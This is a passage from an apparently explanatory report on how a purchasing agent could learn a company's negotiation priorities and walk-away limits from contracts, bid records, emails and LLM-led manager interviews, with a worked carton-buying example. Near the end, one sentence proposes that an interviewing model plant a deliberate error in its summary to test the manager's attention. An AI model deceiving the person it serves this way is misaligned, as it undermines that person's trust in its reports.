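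Since 430 examples are not many to train on, the researchers had a small Llama model write more. In each prompt, they showed it three provisions, with an acceptable and an unacceptable revision of each, and asked for both kinds of revision for a new provision. A filter then compared every synthetic revision with the most similar real ones and discarded it if most of those had the opposite label, which left about 27,000 synthetic revisions.

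To find similar revisions, the system converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding and compares the lists. In a test, it searched the synthetic revisions for a paraphrase of a given revision. The best embedding model ranked the right paraphrase first 56% of the time and in the top ten 90% of the time. Adding a second model, trained to reorder those ten results, put the right paraphrase first 59% of the time.

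The classifier came in two versions. The first prompted Llama with similar labelled revisions and asked for a verdict and a reason. It classified 65.7% of the real revisions correctly, slightly below the 66.7% that accepting every revision would have scored. The second was an ensemble of eight simple statistical classifiers, each trained on the embeddings of a different group of synthetic revisions. It classified 84.7% of the real revisions correctly.

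The published scores also allow an estimate of the mistakes each version made. Llama rejected nearly half of the acceptable revisions, much as GPT-4.1 raised too many false alarms with the confidentiality playbook. The ensemble wrongly rejected only about 23 of the 287 acceptable revisions, but it accepted about 43 of the 143 unacceptable ones. Its confidence tended to be lower when it was wrong, so a lawyer could review the low-confidence cases.

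The classifier would probably score below 84.7% on a new contract. The researchers tested it on the same 430 revisions they had used to filter its training data, which removed synthetic examples that disagreed with those revisions. A cleaner test would have kept some whole contracts out of every step before testing. Three quarters of the unacceptable revisions concerned a handful of provisions, including indemnification, time of performance and insurance, so the classifier may partly have learned which provisions Con Edison's negotiators usually edit.

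When the classifier flags a revision, Llama rewrites it using similar past revisions and related clauses from the same contract. With five examples in the prompt, 67.5% of the rewritten clauses counted as successful. The researchers then trained Llama further, rewarding it for clauses the classifier rated likely to be acceptable, and the success rate rose to 81.9%. But the same classifier was used for both training and evaluation, so a bad clause could count as a success wherever the classifier was wrong. Topollai and colleagues defend the measure as a practical substitute when labelled data are scarce. No Con Edison lawyer or supplier judged the rewritten clauses in their evaluation.

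A more important limitation for negotiation objectives is that the system struggles with changes to budgets and milestone dates, because these depend on numbers. Two payment clauses that differ only in allowing 30 or 60 days probably have very similar embeddings, although the difference is worth 2.5 cents a carton to the buyer. A current LLM would read both numbers correctly, but it would need reliable labels to learn which of them the buyer could accept, and nearly all the labels in this study came from the editing rule.

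### When an edit is a poor label

The rule assumes that negotiators change what they can't accept and leave the rest alone. Both halves of this can be wrong.

In an earlier example, the carton buyer started with a draft price of €1.08 and 30 days to pay, then moved to €1.10 and 60 days. If delivery took 10 days in both versions, the first was worth 0.485 to the buyer and the second 0.50. Both values are above the buyer's reservation value of 0.38, so the buyer would have been right to sign either version. The rule would still label the 30-day term unacceptable, and an agent trained on that label might walk away from good suppliers.

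Some edits correct a name or a cross-reference, and others are opening demands. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) reports that vendors and customers commonly take positions on liability far outside the market norm and regularly fail to win them in negotiation. A customer who deletes a normal liability cap in the first round may be willing to accept it in the third.

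Lawyers can leave text unedited because they lack time, not because they approve of it. In *The Value of M&A Drafting* (2023), Badawi, de Fontenay and Nyarko studied 2,141 merger agreements and identified deals that seemed to have leaked shortly before their announcement, which put the lawyers under time pressure. These agreements contained fewer edits than others based on the same template, presumably because the lawyers had less time to make them.

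A lack of edits can also mean that nobody thought about the clause. In *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts*, Nyarko (2019) examined half a million contracts that companies had reported to the US securities regulator and found that more than half had no clause settling which court would hear a dispute. Whether the clause appeared depended almost entirely on the template behind the first draft, and the usual practice of the law firm that received the draft made no measurable difference. The telecoms company Sprint left the clause out of its agreements with ten regional partners. When they sued over its planned merger, Sprint faced parallel cases in two states, and it bought eight of the ten partners to end the litigation. If a supplier's draft had such a gap and the buyer's lawyers didn't notice, the gap would count as acceptable under the editing rule.

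Robotics researchers face a similar problem when a machine learns from a supervisor who takes over when it makes a mistake. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that assumes the machine is doing well enough whenever nobody intervenes. *MILE* (2025) criticises earlier methods for not modelling why the person chose not to step in, and proposes a model of that choice. *Q-OIL* (2026) finds that the interventions themselves are often worse than the best available action, and recommends using them as soft guidance instead of strict labels. A system that reads contracts could likewise treat edits as soft guidance, giving an edit more weight when the negotiators had plenty of time and came back to the clause in several drafts.

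Edits may still reveal priorities. Badawi and colleagues also used the leaked deals to rank clauses by importance, reasoning that lawyers in a hurry probably keep editing the clauses they value most and neglect others. The ranking agreed with what lawyers say about the most important terms. But it gives only the order of importance, so many different sets of weights would fit it, as with paragraph 5 of the carton policy.

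A ranking of terms by number of edits also reflects the lawyers' priorities, which the rest of the company may not share. World Commerce & Contracting's *Most Negotiated Terms 2024* (2024) surveyed 937 organisations. Limitation of liability ranked first among the terms they negotiated most but ninth in importance, while delivery ranked ninth among the most negotiated and third in importance. One explanation in the report is that the business side may already have fixed the scope and price by the time the lawyers get involved. A model that weighted terms by number of edits could lead the carton agent to fight over liability and give way on delivery.

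### Tolerated and wanted terms

A correct label would show that the company could accept a term, but not that it wanted the term. The distinction comes up in *Chartbrook Ltd v Persimmon Homes Ltd & Ors* (2009), a House of Lords judgment about a badly drafted formula that added either £4.5 million or £0.9 million to the price of a London building site, depending on how it was read. Lord Hoffmann observed that someone who reads only the contract can't tell whether a clause that favours one side was agreed in exchange for a concession elsewhere or was simply a bad bargain.

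Any playbook that lists positions clause by clause separates terms that depend on each other. With delivery in 10 days, the carton buyer should accept 30 days to pay at €1.08 but refuse them at €1.14, because the reservation price for that payment term is €1.115. An entry that gives "30 days" as a fallback leaves out this price limit. A model should therefore extract the price, payment term and delivery time of each deal together.

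Signed terms also depend on who wrote the first draft. Badawi and de Fontenay (2019) examined 867 merger agreements in *Is There a First-Drafter Advantage in M&A?* Two terms tended to favour whichever side had drafted first: the clause that lets the acquirer withdraw if the target's business deteriorates badly, and the period in which the target may look for a better offer. Drafting first had little or no effect on the fees for calling off the deal. Badawi and de Fontenay suggest that a side in a hurry may give way on terms that are complex and hard to value, while still watching sums of money closely.

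If purchasing works the same way, prices and payment terms are better evidence of what a company wants than liability clauses. The Con Edison system also had the most trouble reading these terms. Anyone building a playbook should at least count contracts on the company's own template separately from those on suppliers' templates. Epiq's sample included both.

Bargaining power also changes over time. Common Paper, which provides standard contracts, reports that the share of software agreements capping liability at half of the fees paid fell from 7% in 2024 to 2.5% in 2026. It interprets this as a sign that customers have gained leverage. Customers presumably disliked the low cap just as much in 2024, but a model comparing their contracts from the two years might conclude that they had begun to care more about liability.

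Some terms are mainly a matter of convention. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested six LLMs on 119 recent contracts, asking them to pick the missing clause in each from four options. They were right 87% of the time, and 93.6% of the time when the missing clause matched the default. The models could use the rest of the contract, so convention doesn't explain the whole result. Still, if a model can predict a clause without seeing it, that clause reveals little about the company that signed it. An unusual clause is a better one to ask a manager about.

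Failed negotiations leave no contract, so a file of signed deals contains no refusals. Suppose the worst deal in the carton buyer's file has a price of €1.12, with 60 days to pay and delivery in 10 days, which gives it a utility of 0.44. If the buyer was right to sign and had the same alternatives then as now, the reservation value is at most 0.44, but it could be far lower. Now suppose an email shows that the buyer rejected €1.16 on the same terms, a deal with a utility of 0.32. If that was also the right decision, the reservation value is between 0.32 and 0.44, a range that includes the true figure of 0.38. Records of bids and awards include many such rejected offers, so they allow statistical estimates that signed contracts alone don't.

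### Drafts, comments and approval emails

Topollai and colleagues write that ideally they would have had every intermediate revision of each provision and the reason for each change. A company that has kept its drafts and correspondence can give a model much of this information.

Successive drafts show which terms changed together, like the carton buyer's price and payment term. They also show who proposed a term and who conceded, if the tracked changes still include their authors' names.

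Comments on a draft can explain why the company made an edit. A note beside the payment clause might read, "Finance needs 60 days until the new credit line opens in June." The company's preference for a longer payment term then lasts only until June, which a model couldn't learn by counting signed contracts.

Approval emails help tell a fallback from an exception, a problem that Epiq leaves to its clients. Suppose the head of purchasing had written about the 14-day contract, "Fine this once, the packing line stops on Thursday." A model could leave the term off the list of fallbacks and record the circumstances in which the company accepted it. It could also add a question to the manager's interview about how much a day of delivery is worth when the line is about to stop.

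English courts generally refuse to consider drafts and other records of negotiations when they interpret a contract. In *Chartbrook*, the House of Lords kept this rule, partly because statements made during negotiations are "drenched in subjectivity" and it is often hard to tell one side's hopes from a provisional agreement. The court was trying to establish what a reasonable outsider would have understood both parties to mean. Subjective statements are useful for extracting negotiation objectives because they can show what one party hoped for.

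Messages about a contract need careful reading, because people write to persuade. A buyer who tells a supplier that 60 days is the absolute minimum may be bluffing, and an internal message saying that 30 would do is better evidence. Internal messages can also be misleading, since a purchaser who asks a superior to approve a deal has a reason to make it look good. The extracted record should therefore include the exact quotation, sender, recipient and date of each statement.

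## Estimating priorities and limits from deal records

Unlike a file of signed contracts, tender records can include the bids a company turned down, and comparing these with the winning bid helps show how the company trades one term against another. Suppose the carton buyer pays €1.13 per carton for delivery in 7 days when another supplier offers €1.10 and 12 days, with the same payment term. Getting the cartons five days sooner then seems to be worth at least 3 cents per carton. In the next tender, the buyer turns down €1.14 and 8 days in favour of €1.10 and 12 days, so four days seem to be worth at most 4 cents. Together, the two awards suggest that each day is worth between 0.6 and 1 cent per carton. The true figure in the example is 0.83 cents.

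Real awards rarely fit together this neatly. Buyers misread bids, run out of time or favour a supplier they like, so a few dozen awards will usually imply some contradictory limits. A statistical model can look for the trade-off rates that best fit all the awards, but it needs a table of options and choices, and companies keep much of this information in bid forms, award notes and emails. An LLM could fill in the table, and a statistical model could then estimate what the choices imply. The studies below cover either one of these steps or a related task, such as reading recall notices or predicting how people travel, and none tests both steps on one company's purchasing records.

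### From emails to a table

The table needs a row for every bid, including the losing ones. Here is the first tender again, with an extra bid from a third supplier.

| Bid | Price | Payment term | Delivery | Safety certificate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1.13 | 60 days | 7 days | Yes | Won |
| B | €1.10 | 60 days | 12 days | Yes | Lost |
| C | €1.02 | 60 days | Not stated | No | Excluded |

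Bid C is the cheapest, but it lacks the certificate that the buyer's policy requires for packaging that touches food, so it was ineligible. If the table listed C as an ordinary losing bid, the buyer would appear to have turned down a saving of eleven cents, and the statistical model would underestimate how much price matters. The LLM therefore has to apply the constraints it found in the policy, or find the reason for the exclusion in the award note, before anyone estimates a weight.

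The missing delivery time also needs care, because an invented date would look the same as a real one in the table. According to *Structured Data Extraction from Real Estate Documents* (2026), it is now standard practice to make the model return a fixed set of fields, with an explicit "null" for anything the document doesn't contain. Mohammad and colleagues recommend the same for offers in emails, because a model might otherwise invent a delivery date that the supplier never gave.

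LLMs copy facts quite reliably when the fields are clearly defined. In *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026), four reviewers checked what two models had extracted from 30 car recall notices, and 98.6% of their 720 field ratings were "fully correct". In a second test, 21 researchers checked what a model had extracted from 45 of their own papers. They rated every summary as correct or mostly correct, but found problems in some fields where the model had to classify the paper. Tenders may be similar, since a price only needs copying, while the reason for an award often has to be inferred from a vague note.

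Emails can also make an offer look like a finished deal. *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining* (2026) examines a Japanese online market where private buyers make offers in public comments. When a seller accepted an offer, the buyer failed to complete the purchase 37.4% of the time. Companies probably back out less often, but the table should still have separate columns for what the parties agreed by email and what they signed.

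### What the awards imply

The usual statistical model for a table like this is the conditional logit. It gives each bid a value V, which is a weighted sum of its terms, and assumes that the buyer adds a random error to each value and picks the highest total. The errors represent everything that influenced the choice but isn't in the table. The probability that bid A wins is then

P(A) = exp(V_A) / [exp(V_A) + exp(V_B) + …]

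where exp is the exponential function and the sum in the brackets includes every eligible bid. A program searches for the coefficients that make the recorded awards most probable. Suppose it returns −30 per euro of price, −0.25 per day of delivery and +0.025 per day of credit. Bids A and B have the same payment term, which cancels out, so we can leave it out of the calculation.

V_A = −30 × 1.13 − 0.25 × 7 = −35.65

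V_B = −30 × 1.10 − 0.25 × 12 = −36.00

Bid A leads by 0.35, so its probability of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.35)) = 0.59.

To get a trade-off rate, we divide one coefficient by another. *Discrete Choice Modeling*, a set of lecture slides from New York University, gives this ratio as the general formula for willingness to pay. Dividing the delivery coefficient by the price coefficient gives 0.25 ÷ 30 = €0.0083, so a day of delivery time is again worth 0.83 cents. To get the weights, we multiply each coefficient by the length of its range. The results are 30 × 0.20 = 6 for price, 0.025 × 60 = 1.5 for payment and 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 for delivery. Dividing each by their total of 10 returns the original weights of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25.

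The overall size of the coefficients reflects how consistently the buyer chooses. If all of them were ten times as large, the buyer would choose A 97% of the time instead of 59%, but a day would still be worth 0.83 cents.

The formula depends on strong assumptions, which Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) set out in *Agentic-Priors*. The value of a bid must be a weighted sum, with the same coefficients in every tender. The errors must be independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. The errors aren't independent when two bids share something that isn't in the table. Suppose supplier A enters an identical bid through a subsidiary. The buyer's real choice hasn't changed, so B should still win 41% of the time, but the formula gives 37% to each copy of A and only 26% to B.

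Fitting the model also requires many awards. Suppose we already know the price coefficient, and the buyer keeps choosing between bids like A and B. After 20 tenders, A's share of the wins could easily be anywhere from 37% to 80%, which puts the value of a day between about 0.25 and 1.5 cents. After 200 tenders, the range is still 0.65 to 1.03 cents. In practice, we would have to estimate the price coefficient too. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) show a substantive problem with calculating willingness to pay as a ratio of coefficients. The price coefficient is the denominator, so if the data are consistent with a value near zero, they are also consistent with a very large value for a day.

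### Asking an LLM to do the estimating

A company could skip the statistical model and ask an LLM what the awards imply, but the LLM may bring its own assumptions. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Under that assumption, the carton buyer would appear to place no value on getting delivery a day sooner. The underlying study, *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025), found that models can learn to reason better from examples and apply the skill to new subjects, so this weakness may not be permanent.

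LLMs have also made mistakes when they had to run the statistics themselves. In *Can large language models assist choice modelling?* (2025), several LLMs proposed logit models for a dataset, and in some experiments they also had to estimate them. Only OpenAI's o3 estimated its models correctly, using Python code it wrote. The others got the estimates wrong or made up results, though several did well when they only had to propose a model. Current LLMs are much better at writing and running code, but a company can avoid the risk by using an ordinary statistics program.

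Arcanjo and colleagues tested a way to combine the two. An LLM estimates a person's trade-offs from a description of the person and the choice, using familiar units such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. A formula turns these estimates into starting values for the logit coefficients, which are then adjusted using the person's actual choices. The test used 100 people from each of seven datasets, whose subjects included travel, cars, beer and credit cards.

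With no choices to learn from, this combined method was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate at predicting choices than a logit with no information about preferences. As choices came in, Arcanjo and colleagues compared it with giving the same LLM the choices so far and asking it to predict the next one. The combined method was never significantly less accurate than the LLM alone and was up to 18 points more accurate. The LLM was fairly small and had its reasoning mode switched off, so a stronger one might do better on its own. Also, private individuals made the choices, mostly in surveys, whereas a purchasing manager chooses on behalf of a company.

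The method could still help a company with only twenty awards. The LLM might guess from the policy and its knowledge of the packaging industry that a day is worth about a cent, and the method would then use the awards to correct that guess. But the company shouldn't rely on the LLM to judge how certain the guess is. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked the LLM for a plausible range around each figure, they had to make the ranges about 16 times wider before the method learned from real choices at a reasonable speed. Real data also soon became more accurate than the LLM's guesses. On six of the seven datasets, a survey of about six other people was enough to match them.

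### Upper and lower limits on price

The logit estimates trade-off rates from choices between bids. We again need offers that the buyer accepted or refused outright to find the point where it should walk away. For example, the buyer might have signed at €1.13 and refused a final offer of €1.16, both with 60 days to pay and delivery in 10 days. If both decisions were right and the buyer's alternatives hadn't changed, its reservation price for those terms is between the two prices, as the true figure of €1.14 is.

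Once we have the trade-off rates, deals and refused offers on other terms can narrow the range for the reservation price. For this buyer, a deal signed at €1.11 with delivery in 13 days is as good as one at €1.135 with delivery in 10, because three days are worth 2.5 cents. A refused offer of €1.17 with delivery in 8 days is equivalent to one of about €1.153 with delivery in 10. The reservation price for 10-day delivery must be between €1.135 and €1.153.

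An error in the trade-off rate carries over to these limits. If the statistical model had estimated the rate at 1.5 cents a day, the same two records would imply a reservation price above €1.155 and below €1.14, which is impossible. A contradiction like this is a sign that either the rate is wrong or the buyer's alternatives changed between the two negotiations.

Alternatives often change. If another supplier had offered €1.12 on the same terms by the time of the refusal, the reservation price would have been at most €1.12 that day. The buyer would have been right to refuse €1.16, but we could infer little from the refusal about the reservation price at other times. The LLM should therefore record the date of each offer and the best rival offer at the time. It also has to distinguish final offers from opening ones, because a buyer who refuses an opening offer may be expecting a better one.

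Economists have used similar reasoning on much larger sets of records. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2024) estimates bounds on what eBay buyers and sellers thought an item was worth. Its weakest assumption is that people accept and refuse offers rationally, and a stronger one is that people who value an item more tend to make higher offers. Larsen applied related methods to about 265,000 bargaining sequences in the wholesale used-car trade, which is closer to company purchasing. Both studies estimate how values vary across many traders, so they don't show how precisely these methods could estimate one company's limit.

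Negotiations can fail even when a deal would benefit both sides. This happened to 17–24% of pairs in the used-car trade. For the median product on eBay, 37% of negotiations in which the buyer valued the item more than the seller did ended without a deal. So if the carton buyer's talks with a supplier collapsed, the supplier's lowest price may still have been acceptable to the buyer. Only offers that the buyer actually refused can set an upper limit on what it would pay.

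### Missing bids and unrecorded reasons

Many companies keep the winning bid but lose the others. If bids go missing at random, the main effect is a smaller sample, because under the logit's assumptions the remaining bids' relative chances of winning stay the same. But the missing bids often follow a pattern. Suppose the buyer discards every bid slower than 12 days before filling in the comparison sheet. The record then contains no slow bids that lost, so it can't be used to estimate how much the buyer dislikes them.

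Unrecorded reasons for a buyer's choices can also distort the estimate. Suppose the fast supplier in each tender also makes cartons that never jam the packing machine, and the buyer would pay two cents more per carton for that. If the fast supplier is always five days quicker, the model spreads the two cents over the five days and estimates that each day of faster delivery is worth 1.23 cents per carton instead of 0.83. The agent would then overpay a fast supplier whose cartons jam.

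An LLM can reduce this problem by looking for reasons in the award notes and emails. If it finds several complaints about jammed machines, it can add a column for them, and the statistical model can estimate the value of reliability separately. This works only if some of the fast suppliers in the records were unreliable, or some of the slow ones were reliable. The notes may also be inaccurate, since buyers often write them after the decision to justify it.

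When there is no note, the statistical model can still help find awards that need explaining. If it gives a winning bid only a 5% chance, the table is probably missing something important, and the LLM can add that award to the list of questions for a manager.

### Retailers' choices on an online marketplace

Some online marketplaces already store buyers' options and choices in a database, so researchers don't need an LLM to reconstruct them. *Supplier Selection Criteria under Heterogeneous Sourcing Needs* uses data from a Chinese marketplace where factories sell spare production capacity to retailers. The main dataset contains 21,249 clothing orders placed with 440 suppliers between September 2017 and June 2018. It includes 18 attributes of each supplier, such as price, production time, quality and whether the supplier gives up to 30 days' credit.

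The study uses boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, instead of a conditional logit. The trees predict how many orders a supplier receives for each product and order size, and the study measures how much each attribute contributes to the predictions. Overall, production time contributed about 20% and price 11%. For basic clothes such as T-shirts, price contributed 22% and production time 6%. For fashionable items such as dresses, price contributed about 2% and production time more than 20%. As orders got larger, price came to contribute more than production time.

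This is a problem for a logit that uses the same coefficients for every tender. The carton buyer may also have different priorities for large routine orders and small seasonal ones. Estimating the two sets of priorities separately would be more realistic but would leave fewer awards for each estimate.

The percentages aren't weights in a utility function. If every supplier had a safety certificate, for example, certificates couldn't help predict who got the orders, however much buyers cared about them. The study found that quality mattered less than price and speed, and suggests that retailers may treat quality as a minimum requirement, in which case it belongs among the constraints.

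The study also estimates how much more a supplier could charge for a better attribute without becoming less attractive, which is closer to a trade-off rate. A supplier with a 1% better score for production time could charge 3.8% more on orders of fewer than 300 pieces and 1.0% more on orders of 1,500 pieces or more.

Some of the other estimates are hard to believe. The study reports a coefficient of 0.226 for shipping within 48 hours as a 22.6% premium on small orders. Interpreted the same way, the other coefficients would mean a premium of 35% for up to 30 days' credit and 197% for the right to return goods within 15 days without giving a reason. Only about 2% of the suppliers' listings included that right, so the 197% estimate depends on very few cases.

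The data have other weaknesses. To keep deals private, the study replaces the price a retailer paid with the supplier's average price for similar products on a related wholesale site. It also leaves out suppliers with few orders, which removes many of the options that retailers didn't want. The results describe a large group of retailers, and a single company's priorities could be very different.

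### Explaining choices in words

A table leaves out anything that doesn't fit its columns, such as the full warehouse that made fast delivery useless in an earlier example. An LLM could instead read a set of decisions and describe in words how the buyer seems to make them. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on maths tutoring.

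Researchers gave GPT-4o 320 short conversations in which a pupil made a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply. They asked it to work out how the experts think and write a guide. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that an earlier team had developed by interviewing four expert tutors. GPT-4o then used each guide to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations, and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded. Replies written with its own guide scored 0.246 points higher on average than those written with the interview guide.

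In a second experiment, 456 people who had never taught maths wrote replies, most after reading one of the guides. GPT-4o's guide narrowed the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 points more than the interview guide did.

The replies improved mostly in how caring they were. The differences in usefulness weren't statistically significant in either experiment. General teaching tips from two American colleges did about as well overall as GPT-4o's guide, although the replies based on them were less useful. The method needs a capable model, because guides written by the older Claude 3 Haiku didn't improve its replies. When eight experienced tutors scored a sample of the replies, their scores had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's of 0.71 overall and 0.54 for usefulness.

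The scores don't measure whether GPT-4o described the experts correctly. When GPT-4o used its own guide, its replies scored 0.675 points higher than the experts' replies, so a guide could score well by recommending something the experts don't do. A company would have the same problem if an LLM's account of its purchasing led to deals that looked better but left out something the company cared about. The guides also contain no trade-off rates.

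With deal records, written explanations may be most useful for suggesting new columns, such as free warehouse space, which the statistical model can then test. Letting the LLM write freely at first may work best, because the replies scored slightly lower when Cho and colleagues made GPT-4o fit its guide into three steps.

### Forecasts of demand and supplier prices

Mohammad and colleagues propose using generative models to build the whole utility function from past negotiation records, market trends and other business data. Their simulations don't test this. The main one uses only fuel and metal prices and news articles, with no records of past deals. The petroleum trader therefore cut its stock by 24% instead of 10% because of better demand forecasting.

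Perfect knowledge of future demand and a supplier who agreed to everything would have cut the stock by 31%. For gold and silver, the generative forecast matched this ideal, cutting stock by 17% and 20%, although a conventional forecast had already achieved 16% for silver. In all these simulations, Mohammad and colleagues defined a good deal in advance as one that met demand with as little stock as possible. A system that learned from past deals would have to infer whether the company shared that objective.

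*Negotiation Buddy* (Rhee and Garza, 2025), a master's project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a large healthcare company, used deal records to predict what suppliers would charge. Rhee and Garza collected the rates that 11 suppliers in China charged for software development in 2020, 2022 and 2024, covering 45 roles at three levels of experience. Their program sorted the records into three groups with similar prices, then used the group, the supplier, the role, the year and economic data to predict each rate. Its average error was $6.80, or 9.38%.

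The error would probably be larger in a new tender. The program formed the groups using the rates, so the group label already contained some information about the price it was used to predict. Rhee and Garza also did not reserve the most recent year for testing, although a company would want to predict next year's rates.

The tool gets its information about the buyer from a 14-question questionnaire. Ten of the questions cover how important the purchase is to the company and how risky its supply is, and the tool uses the answers to recommend general negotiating tactics. It doesn't estimate how much the buyer would pay for a better term. *Harnessing generative AI for smarter supplier negotiations*, by Dugundji, Ayala and colleagues, describes an MIT chatbot for a drug company. The chatbot looks up spending and price trends, but it doesn't estimate how much the buyer would pay either, and it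 leaves purchasing managers to decide what matters.

Price forecasts could still help the carton buyer set a reservation value. If Rhee and Garza's method predicted that another supplier would offer €1.14 with 60 days to pay and delivery in 10 days, the buyer would have a reasonable estimate of its best alternative, though it would need a real offer to be sure. The buyer would also need its own weights to turn that offer into a utility or to compare it with an offer on different terms.

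## Interviewing managers

The carton buyer's policy, contracts and bid records don't fully show its objectives. The purchasing manager may be able to supply what is missing, and an LLM could conduct the interview.

The evidence on using LLMs to interview managers comes from related tasks, in which LLMs interviewed people about software they wanted, questioned simulated employees about a database, and talked to strangers after a mock sale. None of these studies used an LLM to interview purchasing managers about their company's objectives. The procedure below therefore combines methods from several fields, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

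### An interview step by step

The interviewer first reviews the documents and lists the utility function values they don't specify, along with any awards the statistical model couldn't explain.

The next step is to ask about recent deals, because a manager may find it easier to describe a decision than to state a rule. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at the German engineering company Siemens. Human researchers interviewed two experts on charts and simulation software separately for 60 to 90 minutes. They asked each expert to describe their usual process, then presented example tasks to draw out rules the expert might not have thought to mention. An agent with the experts' rules and guidelines later scored 2.60 out of 3 for output quality, compared with 0.85 for a simpler system without them.

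An LLM needs explicit instructions to interview this patiently. *LLMREI*, a 2025 study of software interviews discussed below, found that GPT-4o tended to ask several questions at once until prompted not to. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes a ChatGPT-based interviewer instructed to ask one question at a time, wait for the answer, and ask for a concrete example when the answer was vague.

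A vague question usually gets a vague answer. Suppose the interviewer asks the carton manager, "How important is fast delivery to you?" The manager replies, "Very important. We can't have the packing line standing still." The manager may be sincere, but the answer fits a delivery weight of 0.10 as well as one of 0.40.

Suppose the interviewer asks about a real award instead: "In May you paid €1.13 for delivery in 7 days, when another supplier offered €1.10 and 12 days. Would you still have chosen the faster one at €1.15?" The manager says, "No. At €1.14, yes, but for five cents I'd have waited. We had two weeks of cartons in stock." Getting the cartons five days sooner was therefore worth between four and five cents, or 0.8 to 1 cent a day, a range that includes the true figure of 0.83. Because the manager mentioned the stock, the interviewer can also ask what they would have done with only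 three days of cartons left.

The same kind of question works for other trade-offs, such as whether the manager would rather pay €1.12 after 60 days or €1.10 after 30. The interviewer doesn't have to ask about every combination. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (Kovalerchuk and Fegley, 2025) proposes skipping any question whose answer follows from an earlier one. A manager who would sign at €1.12 with 30 days to pay would presumably also sign with 45. The shortcut fails when a usually favorable term can be a drawback, such as five-day delivery when the warehouse is full. The next section covers how to work out exact weights from these answers.

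The interviewer then asks what would happen without a deal: "If this supplier pulled out tomorrow, what would you do?" This is harder to answer with a bargaining position than "What's the most you would pay?", which may get a target or an opening position. The manager might say, "I'd take the other offer, €1.14 with 60 days to pay and delivery in ten." That offer gives the reservation value of 0.38, and the interviewer can ask to see it and when it expires. If there is no other offer, the interviewer can ask how long the stock would last and what a stopped packing line would cost.

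Finally, the interviewer reads the result back to the manager and records any corrections. A list of weights is hard to check, so it is better to describe a choice the agent would make with them: "On these figures, the agent would choose €1.12 after 60 days over €1.10 after 30. Is that right?" The record should include the manager's original words, any correction, the date and who raised the subject.

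| The manager's words | How it came up | What the agent learns | Correction at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For five cents I'd have waited" | Question about the May award | A day is worth 0.8 to 1 cent | Only with at least a week of cartons in stock |
| "I'd take the other offer" | Question about having no deal | The reservation value is 0.38 | The offer expires on the 30th |
| "A longer contract might be nice" | Interviewer's suggestion | Nothing yet | The manager wouldn't pay for it |

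A manager who approves the summary may not have read it closely. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 61 professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources worked through a simulated task and explained their reasoning, partly in conversations with simulated colleagues. GPT-5.4-mini turned their answers into a list of knowledge points. The participants could edit or delete these points but generally made few changes. The list may have been accurate, or they may have wanted to finish. A model interviewing a manager could test how closely the manager reads by including one deliberate error in the summary, as long as it removes the error afterwards.

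### What LLM interviewers find and miss

LLMs seem to be good at asking follow-up questions. In two controlled experiments in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025), GPT-4o's follow-up questions were no worse than human ones in clarity, relevance and informativeness. They were better when the prompt described common interviewer mistakes.

A language model can miss some of what matters in an interview. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had GPT-4o conduct 33 interviews with people, mostly computer science students, who played clients wanting software for a hair salon or a ski resort. With a three-sentence prompt, GPT-4o fully identified 61% of the requirements in the clients' role descriptions and partly identified another 13%. With a longer prompt containing detailed guidelines, it made fewer interviewing mistakes, according to reviewers, but uncovered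 fewer requirements.

Shortly before the interview, the students had read a description of what their client wanted. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test. GPT-5.1 played the clients for 101 website projects, and the score counted only requirements missing from the client's opening request. The best of seven models uncovered 32% of them. The models found almost none of the preferences about visual style, and they often asked their most useful questions late in the conversation. Newer models may do better, but a manager's undocumented objectives are more like these unstated requirements than like the students' role descriptions.

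Questions left until late in the interview may go unasked if the manager has another meeting. When Korn and colleagues' interviewees seemed short of time or interest, GPT-4o politely ended the conversation, sometimes without summarising it or asking who else to talk to. An interview about cartons should therefore include the question about the best alternative early on.

Kovalerchuk and Fegley give an example of a question that a model left out. They prompted Perplexity, a search service that uses several LLMs, for yes-or-no questions that a team should answer before deciding whether to apply for research funding. It returned 20 sensible questions, including one about whether the team had identified potential partners. Kovalerchuk and Fegley pointed out that a team may have identified partners it has never worked with, and added the question "Have you established a relationship with the potential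 partners?"

A decision tree they wrote themselves suggests a wider gap. Seven of its 13 detailed questions concern the applicant's history with the funder or with the official who would oversee the project, such as whether the team would work with that person again. None of Perplexity's 20 questions covers this. This is only one comparison, and the prompt gave no information about the team, so a model with access to the team's files might have asked better questions. But the same omission could easily occur in purchasing. If the interviewer asks whether the carton buyer has another supplier, the manager can truthfully say yes, even if the buyer has never ordered from that supplier and doesn't know whether its cartons jam the packing machine.

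Open questions may reveal factors that nobody has listed, such as the full warehouse. One such question, "What should I have asked?", takes very little time.

### An agent that questions employees

A purchasing manager may not know about the warehouse, so the model may need to interview other employees too. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini et al., 2025) presents an agent that goes from one employee to the next to gather knowledge that nobody has written down. The agent had to describe what each column in a table of company data meant, what type of data it contained and how the columns were related.

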